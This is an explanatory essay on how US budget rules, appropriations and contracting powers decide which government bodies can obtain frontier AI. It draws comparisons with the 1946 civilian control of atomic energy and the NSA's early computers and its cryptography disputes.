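# How funding decides which government bodies hold the most capable AI, and what that means in a crisis

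## How public money becomes AI capability

Governments obtain AI through their departments. A foreign ministry, an army and a health service each have their own budget, computers and legal powers, so they can have very different AI systems in the same year. Whether a department can get the best AI depends partly on the price and partly on the legislature's rules for allocating money.

The best AI at any given time is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that exists. The government bodies that might want one are either defence organisations or civilian agencies. A defence organisation is a body inside a defence ministry or armed service. In the United States, that means the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025. The department includes the National Security Agency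 (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. A civilian agency is any body outside the defence ministry, even if some of its work serves military ends. The US Energy Department is therefore civilian, although its laboratories design nuclear weapons.

### Five levels of capability

A government body can test a frontier model, buy access to it, host it on its own computers, adapt it with further training, or train its own model. The later options in this list tend to cost more and leave the body less dependent on a company.

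Testing AI models needs the least money. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, evaluates companies' models and has published a comparison of leading Chinese and American ones. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, puts its full-time staff at 20 to 30. Testers learn what a model can do, but testing alone doesn't give other departments the right to use it.

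Access to a commercial AI model can cost an agency almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, reached a deal with OpenAI that offered executive agencies ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency. Under such a deal the model stays on commercial machines, and the company can change, limit or withdraw it.

Hosting a model means running a copy of it on computers the government controls. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. An agency that hosts a model can use it on material too secret for a commercial network, if the computer is approved for classified material.

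Adapting a model means training it further on the agency's own data. The US Army's Research and Analysis Center built TRACLM, a family of language models, by training small open models on Army documents, because general models handled military vocabulary badly. The open models it started from were much less capable than frontier models. Companies that sell closed frontier models rarely share the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Without the weights, an agency can retrain a model only as far as the company allows.

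Public bodies can train their own models. In September 2025, for example, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, was still that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training Apertus took little more than one percent of that.

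No government body is publicly known to train a frontier model. The five laboratories that Epoch AI places at the frontier of computing power in late 2025 all belong to companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (then called xAI). Governments once had a larger share of AI supercomputers. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes Epoch AI research which found that companies own 80 percent of them, up from 40 percent in 2019. Epoch AI also tracks large data centres through satellite images and permits. The largest in its *Trends in AI* is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and a secret government site on that scale would be hard to miss. A secret programme in rented space inside a commercial centre would be much easier to miss, so the public record is good evidence that no government trains a frontier model but does not prove it.

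### What a frontier model costs

Grok 4, from July 2025, is the most recent frontier training run with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million and used the equivalent of 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit among analysts. Epoch also estimates that training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a comparable run at the end of 2026 would cost nearly $3 billion. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, gives a range of $3 billion to $5 billion in Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, but Cisco sells equipment to data centres and Patel doesn't explain how he reached those figures.

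Poleg's *The price of the frontier* gives some reason to doubt the higher figures. It finds that the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, far slower than 3.5-fold a year. But the database covers only some models, and companies now publish less about how they train them, so it may be missing the most expensive ones. Half a billion dollars is a reasonable lower estimate for one frontier run, and a few billion is plausible for the newest.

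The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Before it starts, a company pays for experiments, synthetic training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that under 10 percent of it went on the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23 and 12 percent. A government laboratory might hope to save money by copying what companies have already found to work. If that were easy, companies that copy should spend a clearly larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share fits that pattern but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

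A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The estimate is for a typical American site and assumes Nvidia servers and grid power. Most of the money goes on servers, which age fast. The total, spread over the life of the equipment, is about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the servers last only three years. Construction takes about two years.

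Most public budgets are small compared with these prices. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic science outside medicine, has around $9 billion a year. It could pay for one training run like Grok 4's by cutting many grants, but a research effort like OpenAI's in 2024 would take more than half its annual budget, and a gigawatt data centre would take more than four years of its funding. The Energy Department has around $50 billion a year, about half of it for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The Pentagon has more than $800 billion and has requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure, which is more than the price of a gigawatt data centre. Even the Pentagon's budget is now smaller than the world's capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 was approaching $1 trillion a year.

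Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and, by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly $10 billion in the third. Those sums cover serving customers as well as research, so they overstate what a government would need to spend on its own model. But Anthropic's spending also brings in revenue, which no government department can count on.

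### How US money reaches an agency

American federal money passes through stages, and an agency can fail at any of them. Each agency first sends its plans to the White House budget office, which cuts and combines them into the budget that the president sends to Congress, normally in February, for the financial year beginning in October. This budget request has no legal force. An authorisation is a law that creates a programme or lets it continue, often with a ceiling on spending, but it doesn't provide money. The money comes from an appropriation, a law by which Congress lets a named body spend a set sum on a set purpose.

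Congress divides yearly appropriations among twelve bills, each with its own subcommittee and share of the total. One bill contains most of the Pentagon's money. Another funds CAISI's parent department, the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation, so extra money for testing AI tends to come from agencies such as NASA or the Justice Department, and rarely from defence. When Congress misses its October deadline, as it usually does, agencies operate under a stopgap law that generally forbids new programmes.

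The budget calendar is poorly suited to AI. An agency typically begins planning a budget about eighteen months before it can spend the money. If the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year, an agency that budgeted for the correct cost when planning began would have less than a sixth of what it needed when the money became available.

The yearly bills provide discretionary money, while mandatory money comes from other laws and doesn't need an annual vote. Most mandatory money pays for pensions and health care, but Congress can also use it to give a department a large sum through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without votes from the minority party. In July 2025 Congress used reconciliation to provide about $150 billion for defence, available over several years. For a project like a data centre, money available over several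 years is more useful than the same amount voted one year at a time.

Pentagon money is further divided into categories that officials call colours. Research money generally lasts two years, procurement money three, and money for operations and maintenance one. Officials may not use one colour for another's purpose. This works tolerably for a ship, which is designed, then built, then maintained. But software is developed, bought and maintained all at once, and Mahmood reports that AI purchases stall for months, or collapse, because they seem to need all three colours. A pilot scheme lets some software programmes pay for everything from a single account. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology, observed in *Foundations of Future Defense* in 2021 that the Pentagon's system for allocating resources had hardly changed since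 1961.

Government agencies also have difficulty signing long contracts. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing deals worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. An American agency normally cannot make such a promise, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. Congress can grant exceptions, and has long done so for warships and aircraft.

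Some of the money is secret. The US government publishes yearly totals for national and military intelligence spending, with almost no breakdown of either. Much of this spending, including that of the civilian Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), is included in the Pentagon's accounts, and only selected members of Congress and their staff see the details. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much American intelligence agencies spend on AI, and any comparison of defence and civilian budgets based on public figures is incomplete.

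### What else an agency needs

An agency with an appropriation may still be unable to use a frontier model on its most important work. That work is often secret, so it requires classified computing, meaning computers and data centres approved for secret material. Few agencies own any, and those that do own little. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said that, to their knowledge, no one else in the department had that much computing power on classified networks. Mahmood cites the episode as a sign of shortage. Those 28 chips would need about a thousand years to train Grok 4. They could run a model for a limited number of users, which takes far less computing than training one.

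The availability of electricity determines where large AI data centres can be built. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. Based on the comparison in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, that would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Each of these countries could support a one-gigawatt site, and so could any American department that can find land near a sufficient power supply. The Energy Department has such land, and in July 2025 it offered four of its sites to private partners for data centres and power plants.

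Budget tables understate how scarce staff are. In a 2024 study of several frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development cost, and energy for 2 to 6 percent. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200, and the scale for senior appointees at $250,600. Mahmood compares these limits with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Ethics rules may also require recruits to sell shares in a former employer. The Pentagon can get around some of these obstacles by hiring a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal rules at higher pay, and by borrowing staff from companies for fixed terms.

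The Pentagon also has an advantage in contracts. Other Transaction Authority is a legal power to sign agreements outside most procurement regulations, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth has made it the default for buying AI. Congress has extended the power to a few civilian bodies, such as the Department of Homeland Security, but many still lack it. Some civilian units, including CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, have no law establishing them, so a future administration could close them without asking Congress. CAISI received a total of $30 million between 2024 and March 2026, with no regular yearly appropriation.

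Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and wants Congress to give civilian agencies more money and several of the Pentagon's powers. That gives Mahmood a reason to make the gaps between them look wide. But the pay limits and contracting laws are public, and they favour the Pentagon, so it would keep part of its lead in AI even if every department had the same budget.

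### Officials and their departments

The officials who write budgets and laws want things for their own departments. Political scientists use the term "bureaucratic politics" for the view that government decisions result from bargaining among departments with different duties and interests. Graham Allison, known for a study of the Cuban missile crisis, and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, set out this approach in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972). They argued that how officials see a problem depends largely on the posts they hold. Asked about a new technology, a general thinks about what an enemy might do with it, while a diplomat thinks about allies. Neither need be cynical, since each job brings its own information and responsibilities. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, published the same year, Stephen Krasner replied that the theory understates presidents' responsibility, because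 they choose the senior officials and decide whom to listen to.

Agencies also defend their territory. Halperin argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that the dominant group in an organisation has an idea of the organisation's essential mission, fights hardest for what serves it, and resists rivals who come near it. In the 1950s, the US Air Force put manned bombers ahead of ballistic missiles, but it still fought the Army's attempt to operate intermediate-range missiles, and in 1956 the defence secretary ruled in the Air Force's favour.

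Scholars disagree about what agencies want more generally. The economist William Niskanen, in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), assumed that the head of a bureau tries to maximize its budget, because pay, reputation and influence grow with it. The legislature knows what the service is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what the service costs, so the bureau can offer a single large package and refuse to discuss a smaller one. In a simple version, a quantity *Q* of the service is worth *aQ* − *bQ*² to the legislature and costs *cQ* to supply. The legislature would do best at *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/2*b*, but the bureau expands until the total value just covers the total cost, at *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/*b*, twice as much.

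The main doubt is whether officials gain enough from their agency's growth to pursue it. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989), found that the growth of American federal agencies had very little effect on their employees' pay. Niskanen later revised his theory, arguing that bureaus try to enlarge the part of their budget they can spend as they like.

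James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about larger budgets. By autonomy he meant having a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few outsiders able to interfere. He thought they would therefore sometimes turn down money. His example was J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director for decades, who kept the bureau out of drug enforcement, which would have brought more agents and a larger budget but also a serious risk of corruption.

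The two accounts lead to different predictions about how departments would respond to shared AI data centres. Mahmood proposes that the Energy Department and the Pentagon lead the building of classified centres with at least 100,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, which all agencies with secret work would share. If Niskanen is right, both departments should compete to run these centres and prefer larger ones, whereas Wilson's account implies that each would prefer a smaller one of its own.

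## Atomic energy after 1945: civilian control by law

The US Army developed the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme under General Leslie Groves. When the war ended, the Army held the factories, the laboratories, the uranium and plutonium, and the bombs. Under a law of August 1946, Congress transferred all of this to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces regained custody of the bombs over the next twenty years.

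### Two bills

In October 1945 President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. Its sponsors, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, sat on the House and Senate military affairs committees, and the Army helped draft it, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time board with a full-time administrator and deputy. Serving officers could have filled any of these posts, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret study by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

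The leaders of wartime science mostly supported the bill. Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified alongside Groves that only government control could prevent misuse, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories opposed it because they wanted to exchange results freely again now that the war was over, according to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The Nuclear Museum recounts that the Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that the bill amounted to a judgement about how best to do research. Other opponents thought that military officers, with their authoritarian training, would not be responsive enough to the public.

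Truman withdrew his support. On 20 December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians. Groves thought the bill weak on security and objected to civilians holding the weapons. Early in 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened Groves's side, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg won an amendment that created a committee of military officers to work with the commission. Vandenberg did not want "a single closed door" between the commission and either the military or Congress. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

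### What the act provided

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five full-time commissioners the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission became the only lawful owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of any plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Neither companies nor other government agencies could own them, so the Army could not keep a plant of its own. The act also transferred every existing weapon to the commission, which could make more only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year.

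The armed forces kept a role in the program. A military officer had to head the commission's Division of Military Application. The Military Liaison Committee, created by Vandenberg's amendment, had a right to full information on military matters and could appeal decisions it disliked to the president through the secretaries of war and the navy. The provision that mattered most later allowed the president to direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

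Congress set up its own Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of the nine from one party. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy had to go to this committee, which took the subject away from the military affairs committees.

In 1946 Congress gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission generous terms on money and staff. It authorised whatever sums might be necessary and gave the commission four extra years to pay out money it had committed by contract. Congress could also let the commission account for part of its spending by its own certificate alone. The commission could hire outside the civil service rules when it judged this necessary, and skip competitive bidding by certifying that defence required it. Similar powers now help the Pentagon buy AI faster than most civilian agencies can.

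The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's atomic programme at midnight on 31 December 1946. In its first report to Congress, the Commission apologised for the lack of detail because it had been in charge for only about four weeks (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947).

### The dispute over custody

In April 1947 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, shocked Truman with a briefing on the stockpile. The written report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal told him aloud that there were about 13. None was assembled, and there were no competent teams to assemble them.

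The services argued that they could not be ready for war if another agency kept the weapons. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, told Lilienthal that the services needed "actual custody of the completed weapons". Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, objected that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Inspecting the bombs also showed the scientists how to improve them, and Bradbury doubted that the military could learn to do that.

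In May 1948 the two sides met in New Mexico. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the services' joint atomic weapons unit, argued that the men who would use a bomb in battle must have handled and repaired it. He later warned in a memorandum that a function under two authorities could fail through confusion, even if nobody was negligent. Sole control of a function is close to what James Q. Wilson meant by autonomy. Lilienthal conceded only that the commission could not keep custody of weapons sent to bases overseas.

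The Soviet blockade of Berlin began on 24 June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe while the atomic bombs stayed in the United States, and on 21 July Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked for custody of the bombs. The National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), a note dated the next day, records Lilienthal's argument that the bomb was more than another weapon because it had the widest diplomatic implications. Truman said that he was responsible for using the bomb and intended to keep that responsibility.

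Truman refused the request. In a public statement on 24 July, he said the first principle of the 1946 act was that "a free society places the civil authority above the military power" (Truman Library, 1948). In a private letter to Forrestal, he added practical reasons, including the close connection between custody and weapons research. He had also told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

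The commission now had firm legal custody of the bombs but not enough people to look after them. Under a 1949 agreement, military staff did the inspection and routine maintenance at the commission's storage sites, under its supervision. At one permanent site, code-named Baker, the commission had 11 employees and the armed forces had about 500. By 1950 some 1,500 trained servicemen were available nationwide for this work, and the commission had no plan for managing without them. Bradbury's argument about competence was now much weaker, because the military was already doing the job.

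The transfers began in June 1950, shortly before the Korean War, and continued in stages. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so a president could hand over the rest of the weapon and leave the core with the commission.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June and July 1950 | Truman transfers 90 bomb assemblies without cores for training, then approves storing others in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier |
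| April 1951 | Truman transfers a small number of nuclear weapons to the Air Force, which moves them to Guam |
| September 1952 | Truman accepts that the Pentagon should hold all weapons abroad, and as many at home as readiness requires |
| June 1953 | President Dwight Eisenhower releases cores to match the assemblies on ships and at overseas sites where Washington needs no other government's consent |
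| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers the largest bombs at dispersed bases, leaving the commission only a central reserve |
| March 1967 | The commission and the Pentagon agree to transfer the remaining finished weapons |

The commission had little say in the 1951 decision. Its chairman, Gordon Dean, somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked for the weapons. He telephoned the White House, but Truman had decided before the two met. At least one commissioner already considered the commission's custody "an empty concept".

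The last long argument was over bombs above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. From 1955 Eisenhower let the services keep these at their bases, provided the commission retained custody. The commission posted small civilian detachments there, which relied largely on the Pentagon's communications for their orders. The Joint Chiefs complained that the arrangement slowed them down. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson added that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In June 1956 the commission agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended this to every dispersed location. For the next two years, military officers designated by the commission exercised its custody of the largest bombs at those bases.

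### What the commission's money bought

In its first two decades, the commission spent most of its budget on weapons and the uranium and plutonium for them. The historian Buck, in a short history of the agency, describes an early concentration on "the military atom", which produced advanced weapons and made nuclear-powered submarines possible. The exact share spent on weapons depends on how one divides the cost of plants that also supplied fuel for ships and, later, power stations.

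The military largely decided how much the commission had to make. Under the arrangement Truman approved in 1952, the Pentagon stated how many weapons it needed, the commission proposed rates of production, and the president decided. Lilienthal already thought the Pentagon's requirements arbitrary in 1949, but the commission had no evidence of its own to contest them. He also feared that the defence secretary would keep the commission and the State Department out of military planning. That September, the discovery of the first Soviet nuclear test ended any real chance of a smaller programme.

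The stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to 438 in 1951 and about 12,300 in 1959. The services' requests grew faster. In congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin said the Army needed 151,000 weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield. The commission's budget paid for the warheads, so a large request cost the Army less than if it had paid for them itself. This fits William Niskanen's theory only in part, since the Army was trying to enlarge its arsenal through another agency's budget.

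### From the commission to the Energy Department's computers

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new regulator took over licensing civilian reactors, and the weapons laboratories passed to a research agency that became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. The three main laboratories are Los Alamos and Sandia, both based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. The Energy Department designs and builds American warheads, and the Pentagon holds the finished ones.

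The laboratories came to own some of the world's largest computers because the equations for how a bomb's materials compress, heat and burn have no exact solution for a realistic design. A computer approximates the solution by dividing the bomb into small cells and calculating what passes between neighbouring cells over many short time steps. Halving the width of each cell in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. The time steps usually have to be half as long too, so the work increases sixteenfold. A weapons designer can therefore use almost any increase in computing power.

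The commission could pay for such machines before they had much of a commercial market. IBM built its Stretch computer for Los Alamos, which received it in 1961, and the laboratory got the first Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of its time, in 1976. Demand grew after the United States carried out its last test explosion in September 1992, because the laboratories have since had to judge the condition of ageing warheads largely through simulation and smaller experiments. To compensate for the loss of testing, Congress has paid for larger computers.

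In November 2024 Livermore's El Capitan, which cost about $600 million, became the fastest machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers. It has about 44,000 processors suited to both AI and physics. At the lower numerical precision common in AI training, and at a third of its theoretical speed, it would need roughly a year to repeat the training of Grok 4. That is slow compared with the AI companies, but El Capitan is far more powerful than the 28 chips that Central Command acquired for classified work. The machine was funded for a military purpose, but it belongs to a civilian department because of choices that Congress made in 1946. The department's current AI programme, the Genesis Mission, starts with the computing resources that the department holds as a result.

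### How much the law achieved

The act did slow the military down. Truman's refusal held through the Berlin crisis. After 1952 the Pentagon prepared a plan to take the whole stockpile, but suspended it after consulting the commission and the State Department. In 1956 Wilson chose not to press for the largest bombs because he understood that the commission felt strongly about them. Even after the military had custody of the bombs, the Pentagon sought the agreement of both civilian bodies to its plans for sending weapons abroad, and in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson directed it to do so for future plans.

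However, none of this limited the arsenal or kept the weapons in civilian hands. Congress did not have to repeal the rule, because the law made civilian custody the default and let the president depart from it. *The President and the Bomb*'s entry on the act notes that a major revision in 1954 left the section on manufacture and custody substantially unchanged. The commission could argue to each president mainly from principle, while the military services had war plans, trained crews and, from 1950, a war to fight.

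The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) gives a more sympathetic explanation for the outcome. By the 1960s missiles stood ready in silos and submarines, and the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes, which left no time for a civilian to hand over a warhead. The office was writing about a dispute its own department had won, but the technical point is sound. It explains the final transfers better than the early ones, when aeroplanes still carried the bombs.

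Civilian control lasted longest over the decision to use the weapons. The armed forces eventually held nearly all of them but could not fire one without the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance. Eisenhower delegated some of this authority for the air defence of the United States. From the 1960s, coded locks on many weapons provided part of the protection once expected from civilian custodians. The 1946 act contains nothing about use, and civilian control over it came from presidents who insisted on it. The act's provisions on custody gradually lost their effect.

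### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1946 the government already owned almost everything that mattered in atomic energy. Congress had to transfer property from one public body to another, and it promised compensation to the few private owners affected. Companies own today's frontier AI models and most of the computers that train them, a difference that anyone proposing a new Manhattan Project has to address. Unless Congress first took control of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, it could only decide whether a civilian agency or the Pentagon should be their customer.

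Only one agency can hold a given bomb at a time, but a model's weights can be copied in minutes, so the Pentagon and the State Department could run the same model on the same day. They would compete instead for classified computing and the staff to use it, which depend more on appropriations than on legal ownership.

The check that worked best for nuclear weapons, requiring the president to approve their use, would be hard to apply to AI. A president can reserve that decision because it rarely arises, but analysts and planners may consult an AI model thousands of times a day, and no president could approve each use.

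The experience at site Baker applies more easily to AI. The commission had legal custody of the bombs there, but it depended on another department for nearly all the people who understood their condition. CAISI, with its small staff, could be in a similar position if Congress gave it authority over the Pentagon's models without the money to examine them.

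## The NSA and cryptography: a secret budget and a lost monopoly

Congress gave atomic energy to a civilian agency in 1946, but codebreaking stayed with the armed forces. In October 1952 Truman signed a secret directive that combined most of their codebreaking in the NSA. For about 25 years the agency had almost no American rival in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, and it owned some of the most advanced computers in the world. When university researchers began to catch up in the 1970s, the NSA tried to influence what others funded and published.

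### Secret money and early computers

The NSA's budget is part of the intelligence spending that the government keeps secret. A 1959 law also lets the agency withhold information about its activities and the number and names of its staff. The best public figure for its budget comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked in 2013. They put the agency's request for that year at about $10.8 billion, while the National Science Foundation had about $7 billion for all the fields it funds.

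Codebreaking had always needed a great deal of labour, according to one declassified NSA history, so codebreakers had reason to buy computers early. By 1947 the Army's and Navy's codebreaking organisations had both decided to get general-purpose machines, though according to another NSA history neither knew which design would work. The Navy's Atlas, finished in late 1950, had 2,700 vacuum tubes and cost about three times the original estimate.

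An NSA paper from about 1954, which Benson (2024) reproduces, lists the Atlas computer at $1.3 million and Atlas II at $2.3 million. The agency then had five computers and expected two more within a month, while the largest installation it knew of elsewhere had three. The writer asked readers to help keep this out of the newspapers.

The agency's best-known early machine was Harvest, a joint project with IBM. Its central processor was a version of Los Alamos's Stretch computer. IBM added an automatic tape library and a unit that could run a set of tests on long streams of text. Harvest could search seven million messages for 7,000 key words in under four hours. IBM built only one, which the NSA used from 1962 to 1976. The agency later bought supercomputers from commercial makers, including a Cray X-MP that it ran from 1983 to 1993.

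General Ralph Canine, the NSA's first director, also wanted a machine that could run at a billion cycles a second. According to ClearanceJobs, the resulting programme, Project Lightning, cost $25 million over five years, and its contractors included IBM, RCA, General Electric and three universities. Lightning paid for research on fast circuits and never produced a complete computer, though ClearanceJobs wrongly describes Harvest as its product. Commercial processors reached Canine's target in 2000.

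This spending helped create the commercial computer industry. Former Navy codebreakers founded Engineering Research Associates, which built both Atlas machines and sold commercial versions of them. One of its engineers, Seymour Cray, later designed the Cray-1. The NSA's museum calls the agency a "silent partner" of private industry and traces many commercial computers to designs first made for the agency.

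NSA's *Growing Up with Computers*, from about 1970, claims the agency had probably done more for computer research than any other organisation. The Air Force has at least as good a claim. In the 1950s its air defence network, SAGE, brought IBM about half a billion dollars, twenty times the cost of Lightning. The same text credits the NSA with the first transistorised computer, but the University of Manchester had an experimental one running in 1953, several years before the NSA's.

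### The key length of DES

By the early 1970s, banks and government offices were sending sensitive data between computers and needed a cipher they could trust. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, invited proposals and received a strong one from IBM. The bureau had few people who could judge a cipher, so it turned to the NSA. Like the Atomic Energy Commission at site Baker, the bureau had the legal responsibility but relied on a defence organisation for the expertise.

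A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. An attacker who knows how the cipher works can try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. An earlier IBM cipher had used a 128-bit key. According to an internal NSA history by Thomas Johnson, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the new cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The bureau published the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

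Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, objected that DES's 56-bit key was too short. They estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would cost $20 million and could try all 2⁵⁶ keys, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, in 20 hours. The same machine would have needed less than five minutes for a 48-bit key and about seven months for a 64-bit key. In 1977 the NSA was one of very few organisations that could have afforded such a machine. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

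Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to replace one group of bits with another. Later evidence favours the agency. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the outputs differ, which can reveal the key. DES resisted this attack unusually well.

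Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained why in 1994. IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. The company kept quiet at the NSA's request, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. It is less clear how much of the improvement was the NSA's work. Alan Konheim of IBM recalled that the S-boxes came back from Washington changed, while Walter Tuchman, who led the project, denied that the agency had dictated any of the design. Either way, the NSA knew about the attack and approved a cipher that could resist it. But it also pressed for a shorter key, a weakness that an agency with a large computing budget was best placed to exploit.

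### Public-key cryptography

Anyone using DES had to share a secret key with the other party in advance. In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two strangers could agree on a secret over an open line. They also proposed ciphers with two keys, one public and one private. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised a practical one, now called RSA.

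In RSA the receiver chooses two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* together with a number *e*. The sender turns a message *m* into *c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *m*ᵉ by *n*. The receiver recovers *m* by calculating *c*ᵈ mod *n*, where *d* is a private number chosen so that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, and the receiver recovers 4 by calculating 31⁷ mod 33. Anyone who can split *n* into its two primes can calculate *d*. Splitting 33 is easy, but no one knew a fast way to split numbers hundreds of digits long.

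Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, had found the same ideas between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. The secrecy gave it only a few years' lead. The American researchers had worked partly on grants from the National Science Foundation, whose budget the NSA did not control.

### The dispute over research grants

In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation and suggested that the law gave their agency authority over funding for cryptographic research. The foundation's lawyers could find no such law. The foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals, but kept the decision on grants for itself.

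That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper that such publications might break the law on arms exports. The agency said Meyer had written as a private citizen. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present two students' papers himself at a conference that autumn, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests.

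In 1980, the foundation told Adleman that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his proposed research. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency could then restrict the results, and the foundation eventually provided the grant. The NSA's secret budget had kept it ahead in cryptography for decades, but gave it no say over work that others financed. Its offer to Adleman was an attempt to regain control of the field, since as the funder it could have set the terms.

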